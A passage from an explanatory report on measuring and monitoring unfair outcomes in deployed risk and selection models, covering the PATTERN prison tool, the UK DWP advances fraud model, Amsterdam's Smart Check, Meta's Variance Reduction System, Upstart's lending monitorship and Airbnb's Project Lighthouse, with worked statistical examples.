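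Different base rates explain only part of this difference. In the 2019 cohort, 50% of Black men and 43% of White men reoffended. By Chouldechova's equation, if the tool had had the same precision and false negative rate for Black men as for White men, the false positive rate for Black men would have been about 25%. The actual rate was 41%. Most of the rest comes from how the points are distributed. Criminal history can add up to 40 points, and 33% of White men were in its lowest band, compared with 12% of Black men.

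The new cut-offs could not have closed the gaps in the earlier table, because those gaps depend on the score, not the category. The department acknowledged this when it made the change. Two people from different groups with the same score are still put in the same category, even though one of them is less likely to reoffend.

### Why yearly measurement did not remove the gap

The Act requires the department to reduce disparities as far as possible, but sets no maximum acceptable gap and no deadline for reducing it. The institute could therefore find a gap of 3 points, then 5, then nearly 7, and call it its leading concern each time, without breaking the law. In 2022, to address the gap, the institute consulted eight experts in statistics, law and criminology, and the department held meetings with lawyers, researchers and campaigners. Another statistician joined the review team in 2023, but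 none of these steps had changed the score by August 2024.

Part of the reason is technical. The consultants tried finding the item that contributed most to the racial differences, adjusting its points, and repeating. This reduced some gaps but could widen others, because the tool overpredicts for some groups and underpredicts for others. For example, lowering the weight of criminal history might help Black men on the general scale but worsen the underprediction for Native American men.

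Adding or subtracting points by race would work much better. The consultants calculated that, for men released in 2014 and 2015, this would have meant subtracting 1.4 points from Black men's scores and adding 15.2 to Native American men's. PATTERN already has separate scales for men and women, but treating people differently by race raises constitutional questions about equal protection. Many Native American prisoners would also lose their extra credit. Calibration can thus mean treating some disadvantaged groups more harshly, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks of fairness mainly as relief for those groups.

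The large underprediction for Native Americans may itself come from poor records. According to the 2021 review, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national law enforcement system until recently. Someone whose arrests are missing from the records would get a risk score that is too low. If so, the criminal records need fixing, and the gap could shrink as reporting improves even if the tool stays the same.

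The outcome data have a similar weakness, because an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions instead. The institute hopes that this will reduce some of the differences, but it might increase them. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, arrests overstate how often Black people reoffend. Their true rate at a given score would then be even lower than the figures above suggest, and the overprediction would be larger. Convictions exclude some arrests based on weak evidence, but they also depend on prosecutors and courts.

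The yearly reviews also lag years behind the releases they cover. The institute waits three years for outcomes and then needs time for the analysis, so an August 2024 report covered people who left prison in the year to September 2019. Everyone reviewed so far left prison before PATTERN was in use. Like the hospital studies, the reviews therefore apply the tool to past cases and don't show how its use affected anyone.

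The next review was to cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020, which would include the first people who had been subject to the tool. Its results would be harder to interpret because a low score can lead to earlier release, which may itself affect reoffending, and because the pandemic changed both releases and policing. The institute does not appear to have published the review by December 2026. According to GAO, the Justice Department's separate duty to report to Congress each year on the Act expired in 2025. GAO warns that Congress may now lack information it needs, and its *Federal Prisons* recommends that Congress consider extending the duty.

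### Checks on benefit advances in the United Kingdom

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests, and staff approve or refuse those it rates as high risk. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal analysis from that February had found statistically significant differences between groups in how the model selected people. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

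The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, from April 2024 to March 2025. The department estimates that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million that year.

The department asks claimants about ethnicity, religion and other characteristics, but answering is optional. It will analyse a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of those the model rated as high risk had. The department says age was therefore the only legally protected characteristic it could examine, because everyone gives a date of birth. It also examined three characteristics that it classifies as not protected: nationality, whether the claim came from a couple, and whether the claimant had reported an illness.

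A response rate below 70% is a good reason to distrust a simple comparison, but it does less to justify publishing nothing. The department could report "not stated" as a separate group, or follow up a random sample of the people who did not answer. Under the present rule, a model could refer one ethnic group far more often than another for years without any figure for the difference appearing in the official assessment.

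The assessment compares each group with the largest group on the share of requests that the model refers and on precision, the share of referrals in which staff then refuse the payment. The last column is calculated from the published ratios and assumes that half of the largest group's referrals are correct, because the assessment does not give the underlying rates.

| Group (comparator) | Referred | Precision | Department's view | Wrong referrals per request |
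|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent | 1.3 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent | 0.9 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent | 4.0 |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent | 87 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent | 2.3 |
| Couples (single people) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent | 1.5 |
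| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent | 0.5 |

People aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of requests, and most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit, so their figures are weak evidence about older people in general. Their referral rate was 49.24 times that of people aged 35 to 44. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the model can have referred at most about 2% of those aged 35 to 44 (100 ÷ 49.24). For ages 55 to 65 the limit is 5.7%.

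### When two gaps point the same way

The department treats a result as good if the two ratios move in the same direction, and treats a mismatch as a reason to look further. It reasons that if fraud is more common among requests from one group, a working model should refer more of them and be right more often when it does. If fraud is less common, both figures should be lower.

This makes some sense, but it ignores the size of the gaps, which can lead to serious mistakes, as the result for couples shows. Referrals of couples were only 0.24 times as likely to be correct as referrals of single people. If half of the referrals of single people were correct, then 12% of the referrals of couples were, and the other 88% delayed or complicated a legitimate request. The department counted this as a good outcome because couples were also referred slightly less often.

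Being referred less often does not make up for it. Let R be the ratio of referral rates, d the ratio of precision, and P the precision in the comparator group. The ratio of wrong referrals per request is then

$$R\times\frac{1-dP}{1-P}$$

For couples, R is 0.83 and d is 0.24, so this exceeds 1 when P is above about 21%. If more than about a fifth of the referrals of single people are correct, then a couple is more likely than a single person to face a mistaken check.

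Improving the model can even worsen a group's result under this rule. If the department made the model's referrals of couples slightly more accurate than its referrals of single people, the two ratios would point in opposite directions. Couples would then move from "consistent" to "inconsistent" although fewer of them faced needless checks.

The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, with nearly the same precision (a ratio of 0.97, which could be due to chance). A test of equal precision would pass the model on nationality and fail it on couples, while the department did the opposite. The department's concern about nationality is still reasonable, because under the formula non-UK nationals get at least 2.27 times as many wrong referrals per request as UK nationals, whatever the value of P.

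The model's precision could be lower for couples even if it holds them to the same standard as single people. As with police searches, this could happen if most referred couples are just past the cut-off and most referred single people are far past it. But a difference this large would be possible under the same standard only if the cut-off were low. If the scores were accurate and couples' precision was 12%, the model would have to refer people whose risk of fraud was 12% or less. The department could check whether the standard is the same by comparing couples and single people with similar scores.

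Precision also depends on caseworkers' decisions, because the department counts a referral as correct when a caseworker refuses the payment, even though a refusal does not prove fraud. The department does not show caseworkers the risk rating or tell them whether a case came from the model or the control group, so this information cannot influence their decisions. Caseworkers may still have habits of their own, such as refusing more readily when documents come from abroad. Such a habit would raise the measured precision for non-UK nationals and hide some of the mistaken referrals.

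### The department's defence

The department concluded that concern about discrimination was minimal and that it was reasonable to keep the model running. It pointed out that a person always makes the decision, that a refused claimant can ask again, and that a refusal does not affect the main claim. It credited the model with helping to cut the estimated scale of advances fraud by more than half. Asking everybody for evidence instead would slow down all legitimate requests.

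The delay figures are the best part of this defence. When staff approved a request that the model had referred, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud check had picked out. One day is a modest burden for most people, although it can matter to someone without money for food. But the median does not show how long the longest delays were. If a tenth of the referred claimants waited two weeks, and they were mostly older or foreign, the median could still be one day. The assessment does not break delays down by group or estimate how often staff wrongly refuse someone.

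The department also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. That sample combines randomly chosen low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this means that half the sample came from each category, the model could appear at most twice as effective. For example, if 50% of high-risk requests and no low-risk requests were fraudulent, 25% of the sample would be fraudulent. The 2.9 figure makes sense only if the department drew the same fraction of each category, or weighted the results to match all requests.

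The department could use the low-risk half of that sample to estimate how often the model misses fraud in each group, which it cannot learn from referrals. The department says it uses the sample to watch for missed cases, but it publishes no figures on them by age or nationality. Fraud may be too rare among low-risk requests for a useful comparison. If so, publishing the counts would still show how limited the evidence is.

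Because of the results for older people and non-UK nationals, the department promised to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis. The published tables pool a whole year, so they cannot show whether the gaps were growing. They can serve as a baseline if the next analysis uses the same groups and definitions, but ratios alone will not show which group's referral rate changed. If the rate for people aged 55 to 65 fell from 2.80 to 1.40 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, the model could have halved the older group's rate or doubled the younger group's.

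### Amsterdam's pilot

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. It did not use nationality or gender as inputs, but when the city tested it before launch, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others, and the gap in the tests largely closed. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city abandoned the model rather than correct it again.

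A short pilot provides in effect only one measurement after launch, so it can't establish that this difference is fairness drift. The comparison is between a test on old records and the first results from live applicants, who can differ from the people in those records for reasons unrelated to time.

Chance is one possible explanation. Suppose a pilot included 100 women and 100 men whose applications had nothing wrong, and the model flagged 40 of the women and 30 of the men. The gap would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The city also compared many groups, by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. The city's comparisons overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

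Another explanation is that the model was used on a different set of people. The city had trained and tested it on past investigations of people whom staff had chosen, but in the pilot the model screened incoming applications itself. The invented example below shows how this could reverse a gap even if neither the applicants nor the model changed. All the applicants in it are legitimate, so every flag is a mistake.

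| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated by staff in the past | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 30 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| Of the others, flagged by the model | 180 (20%) | 70 (10%) |
| Flagged among all applicants | 210 (21%) | 160 (16%) |

In this case, staff had investigated the most suspicious-looking applicants in each group, but had gone much further down the list for people without Dutch nationality. This left few suspicious-looking applicants uninvestigated in that group, but many among Dutch applicants. A test on the investigated cases found that the system wrongly flagged both groups at the same rate, but the live system then wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. If the developers had reweighted the data to produce the equal rates in the test, they would have caused part of the later gap.

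This seems more likely than drift to explain the reversal by nationality, though it does not obviously explain the result for women. To test which explanation is right, a city can run the original and the reweighted model on the same live applicants. If only the reweighted model disadvantages Dutch applicants, the correction went too far. If both do, the live population differs from the test cases. A longer pilot would reduce the role of chance but expose more people to a model already under suspicion.

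When the pilot ended, staff resumed the first screening, which Smart Check had been doing. Their decisions can also be unequal, and a city that ends its pilot without measuring them cannot know whether applicants are better off.

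## Company systems monitored under settlements and voluntary programmes

When the US government accused Meta of showing housing advertisements unequally, the remedy was to measure each advertisement's audience and correct it while the advertisement ran. Meta can't choose by hand who sees each advertisement on Facebook and Instagram, so it couldn't simply drop its system as Amsterdam did after one pilot, where staff could screen applications themselves.

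The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022. It alleged that Meta's software used data about sex and race to predict which users would find an advertisement relevant, so the people who saw housing advertisements differed from those the advertiser had targeted. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to build what the parties called the Variance Reduction System.

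### How the correction works

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days.
2. It calculates a baseline, weighting each of these people by the number of advertisements they saw in that time. If 100 eligible men saw 10 each and 100 eligible women saw 30 each, the baseline is 25% men and 75% women.
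3. Once the advertisement is running, Meta compares the baseline with the actual audience, counting impressions, or each time the advertisement appears on someone's screen. Sex comes from users' profiles, and race or ethnicity from BISG estimates with random noise added for privacy.
4. Software raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the two closer together, and the comparison starts again.

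The bid matters because advertisements compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen. The one with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The action rate is the predicted chance that the user does what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. With a bid of 20, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.05, the total is 0.45, and the advertisement loses to a rival with a total of 0.50. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.53 and the advertisement wins.

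Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the software that makes this choice receives the latest measured gap and a numerical summary of the user, but never the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment tends to narrow the gap. Advertisers never see the multiplier or its effect on what they pay.

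### Variance and coverage

"Variance" has a special meaning in the settlement. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the actual impressions:

$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\,\text{baseline share}_g - \text{actual share}_g\,\right|$$

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
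| Actual impressions | 4% | 20% | 66% | 10% |

Here the variance is half of 6 + 0 + 6 + 0, or 6%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the baseline.

Coverage is the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within a limit, either 5% or 10%. If five advertisements have variances of 2%, 4%, 6%, 9% and 14%, coverage is 40% at the 5% limit and 80% at the 10% limit.

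Variance is a poor measure of how small groups are treated. In the table, Black users received only 0.40 times the impressions that the baseline implies, yet the advertisement is well within the 10% limit. Even if it had been shown to no Black users, its variance could have been 10%, which still passes. A ratio for each group, as in the four-fifths rule, would reveal the shortfall.

### Targets and results

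The U.S. Department of Justice and Meta agreed on coverage targets in January 2023. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the targets and the appointment of the consultancy Guidehouse as independent reviewer. The department consented to Guidehouse, which Meta had proposed and whose fees Meta paid.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) gives the first results, and four later reports have the same title. The table shows coverage for housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions, and the target in brackets.

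| Period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race or ethnicity, within 10% | Race or ethnicity, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 87.6% (80.6%) | 78.1% (68.5%) | 75.6% (69.7%) | 52.1% (48.5%) |
| May–August 2023 | 93.5% (84.8%) | 86.7% (73.4%) | 80.1% (74.0%) | 57.6% (52.6%) |
| September–December 2023 | 93.8% (90.2%) | 83.8% (78.3%) | 81.3% (80.1%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |
| January–April 2024 | 94.2% (90.2%) | 84.2% (78.3%) | 81.4% (80.1%) | 59.5% (56.8%) |
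| May–August 2024 | 93.7% (90.2%) | 86.3% (78.3%) | 83.8% (80.1%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

Meta met every target each time. It also met a separate, higher set of targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. In the last period, 95.1% of those advertisements were within 10% for sex, against a target of 91.7%, and 85.5% were within 10% for race or ethnicity, against a target of 81.0%.

The improvement over time is harder to judge. In 2023 the figures covered only advertisements that started and finished within the four months, whereas from 2024 they covered all that finished in the period, including long-running ones. The series also begins after the system's launch, so it can't show how uneven delivery was before.

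If Meta had missed a target once, it would only have had to explain the cause and how it would fix the problem. The formal dispute procedure, which could end in court, became available only after two misses in a row.

### What the reviewer could check

For each advertisement, Guidehouse received the baseline and actual impressions by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. It recalculated variance and coverage from these totals, and its figures matched Meta's to the decimal place in all five reports. The match rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic but doesn't show that the totals were right. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test advertisements.

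Because records of individual users were not available, Guidehouse created records for about 10,000 fictional people, using surnames and ZIP codes from the census. Guidehouse and Meta each ran these records through their own software. Meta's version classed 686 people as Black on average, and Guidehouse's classed 703. Meta attributed the difference to the noise added to protect privacy.

The invented data also showed how much the results depend on technical choices. Noise usually made Meta look worse, raising the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%. For one advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data, so a single measurement is a poor guide to any one advertisement's variance. The BISG cut-off had a larger effect. When Guidehouse assigned a race only to people whose estimated probability exceeded 50%, 96.0% of the invented advertisements were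 within the 10% limit, compared with 59.5% at a cut-off of 60%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice of 50% as standard practice, and real advertisements may be less sensitive to the cut-off, but a target is of little use unless the agreement also specifies how to estimate race.

The reviews did bring real faults to light:

- Meta estimates each baseline from a sample of up to 6,000 eligible users. While following up a Guidehouse test, it discovered that many samples were too small. In late 2023 about 10% of them contained less than three quarters of the users requested, according to Guidehouse's March 2024 report, although the design called for an alert if more than 1% did. Meta replaced the faulty component in January 2024.
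- The calculation for early 2024 left out some advertisements that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as credit. Guidehouse added them back in June 2024, and Meta still met the targets.
- The noise can occasionally flatter the results, for instance when many advertisements have few impressions. Guidehouse examined this in October 2024 and concluded that it had not affected compliance.

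Guidehouse had reported in October 2023 that Meta's samples had the same mix of sexes and races as random samples. That earlier check used artificial data and could not reveal that the live system was returning too few people.

### A test with paired advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying advertisements. They ran each one twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the correction on, and once without the label. Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. These six subjects, with three audiences each and separate tests for race and sex, made 36 pairs. Every advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

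Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so researchers built their audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race. They included only Black voters from some media markets and only White voters from others, so they could infer viewers' race from the market where each advertisement appeared.

The correction was effective by the settlement's own measure. It reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs. The team couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it as the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which meant those advertisements were bound to look close to it. But the estimate, 42% Black and 45% male, nearly matches the make-up of the uploaded lists once Meta had linked them to real accounts (43% and 45%), so the result is probably sound.

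On the same budget, the corrected advertisements also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. The two versions in each pair ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may explain some differences within individual pairs, though this should largely even out over 36 pairs.

In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which no settlement sets a target. The system had a much weaker effect on these than on housing advertisements. The hair advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without the correction, 55–60% when the advertisement was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 43–44% when it was labelled as housing. This comparison used only one advertisement and three audiences, but the pattern was the same each time.

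### Meeting the target without helping anyone

Suppose the baseline is half men and half women, and each person sees an advertisement at most once. Without correction, the advertisement reaches 400 men and 600 women, a variance of 10%. Any one of four changes would bring the variance to zero.

| Change | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise men to the women's level | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
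| Move 100 places from women to men | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cut women to the men's level | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Cut both | 350 | 350 | 700 |

The last two rows show levelling down, which closes a gap by reducing what the better-off group gets without helping the other group. If the total is fixed, somebody has to lose places for the gap to close, and that may be fair, but in these two rows nobody gains. The settlement does not distinguish between these outcomes, because variance depends only on shares.

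Imana and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. In four of six pairs for the hair advertisement, both groups saw less of it with the correction on. Six pairs for one product are too few to establish how common this is among real housing advertisements, but reach fell on average across all 36 pairs, so it is plausibly not rare.

Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has perfectly balanced impressions. Coverage has a similar defect, because an advertisement with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using 32,867 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total. Under the race target, 19% of larger advertisements may exceed the 10% limit. If those were the 19% with the most impressions, they would account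 for 79% of all impressions.

There is no evidence that Meta exempts large advertisers. Its coverage is slightly higher for advertisements with over 1,000 impressions than for the full set, which is mildly reassuring, but the published figures don't show coverage separately for advertisements with millions of impressions. Guidehouse had impression counts for every advertisement, so it could have settled the question by reporting coverage for each range of impressions.

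The cost to advertisers also seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did with the same money. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves because Meta bars them from targeting by race or sex. Meta could divide budgets for them using the estimates it already makes, but openly dividing spending by race might attract legal objections that adjusting bids does not.

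*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the non-profit Upturn, makes the same criticisms. It draws on the experiments above, and two of the researchers gave feedback on it, so it isn't independent evidence. Ebadolahi adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics, such as being Black and a woman. She also wants goals that don't depend on earlier deliveries. Meta's baseline depends on them because it gives more weight to people who have recently seen more advertisements.

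Meta does not appear to have answered these points in public. The closest thing to a defence came earlier, when its head of civil rights argued in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that methods for fair advertising were still developing and that the company could not wait for a consensus before acting.

### After the court's oversight

Meta's obligations ended on 27 June 2026. Neither the company nor the government appears to have announced whether the system still operates. The policy tracker ConductAtlas recorded in July 2026 that advertisers still had to declare housing advertisements, but that doesn't show what Meta does with the declaration.

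Public evidence became scarce well before the deadline. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last covering August 2024. A review every four months would have produced about ten. An outsider could still check whether the correction is running by repeating the paired test, whose 72 advertisements had a combined budget of $1,440.

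### Upstart's lending model

Upstart's software helps banks decide on personal loans using applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay more for a loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

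The tests, which no court had ordered, estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses. They showed that the model approved Black applicants less often than White applicants, by a margin that was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

Relman Colfax then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a version of the model that narrows the gap but still serves the lender's purpose. It identified a candidate, but the two sides could not agree on how much predictive accuracy Upstart should have to give up. The monitorship ended in 2024 with the dispute unresolved.

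A monitor and a lender can disagree about whether an alternative model is accurate enough to replace the existing one. Suppose the existing model ranks a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays 70.0% of the time, and the alternative does so 69.8% of the time, with a margin of error of half a point. If the alternative raises the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 0.75 to 0.82, the monitor can reasonably say that switching brings a real gain with no measurable loss of accuracy. The lender can reply that the same loss in each of ten updates would add up to 2 points, which is measurable.

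Selective labels make the comparison even harder, because the alternative model would approve some applicants whom the current model rejects, and nobody knows whether they would repay. Upstart could find out by approving a few of them at random. Both sides could also agree beforehand on the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb started Project Lighthouse in 2020 with the civil rights organisation Color Of Change to find out whether guests of different races in the United States are equally able to book a stay. The project measures the booking success rate, which is the share of attempted bookings that go through. Hosts make many of these decisions, so the rate reflects both their choices and Airbnb's rules.

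The project records perceived race instead of asking guests to report their race. An outside contractor looks at a guest's first name and profile photo and notes the race that a person would probably assume. Perceived race suits the purpose because a host who discriminates acts on the same clues. It would be a poor substitute for self-reported race in a study of lending software, which doesn't use photographs.

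Airbnb keeps the perceived-race labels separate from guests' accounts. Before analysis, it slightly alters the booking records so that at least five people share each combination of values, such as four requests and three acceptances, and those people include at least two perceived races. This prevents someone who knows a guest's booking history from using it to determine that guest's label. The changes make the analysis somewhat less precise, so Airbnb used simulations to test whether it could still detect a gap.

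In 2021 the booking success rate was 94.1% for guests perceived as White and 91.4% for guests perceived as Black, a difference of 2.7 points. The ratio of 0.97 is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but bookings by guests perceived as Black failed about one and a half times as often (8.6% versus 5.9%). The success rate also leaves out bookings that guests don't attempt because they expect rejection. These guests may look only at homes that need no approval from the host, and their successful bookings would make the gap look smaller.

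Airbnb made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which confirms a stay without asking the host. This removes an opportunity for hosts to discriminate, and the change does not require using anyone's race. It narrows the gap in successful bookings by helping the group that does worse, rather than by reducing successful bookings for White guests.

### Who decided, who saw the data and what changed

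| | Meta | Upstart | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measure | Meta and the Justice Department, with court approval | The monitor, under an agreement with the company and two advocacy groups | Airbnb, after consulting civil rights groups |
| Source of race data | Estimates from surname and ZIP code | Estimates from names and addresses | A contractor's judgement of name and photo |
| What outsiders saw | The reviewer saw totals for each advertisement | The monitor saw test results and published its findings | The contractor saw names and photos, and the public sees overall rates |
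| Who could force a change | The court, until June 2026 | Nobody | Nobody |
| What changed | Bids for housing advertisements | The proposed alternative was left in dispute | More guests could book without a host's approval |

Enforcement seems to have mattered most where the remedy cost money. Airbnb voluntarily widened Instant Book at little expense, while Upstart did not accept a model that it feared would predict defaults less well. Meta offers the clearest comparison because it applied the same system with binding targets for housing advertisements and without them for job and credit advertisements. The correction was far stronger for housing. But the court could enforce only the settlement's written terms, which set no minimum for the number of people an advertisement should reach, so a fall in reach did not breach them.
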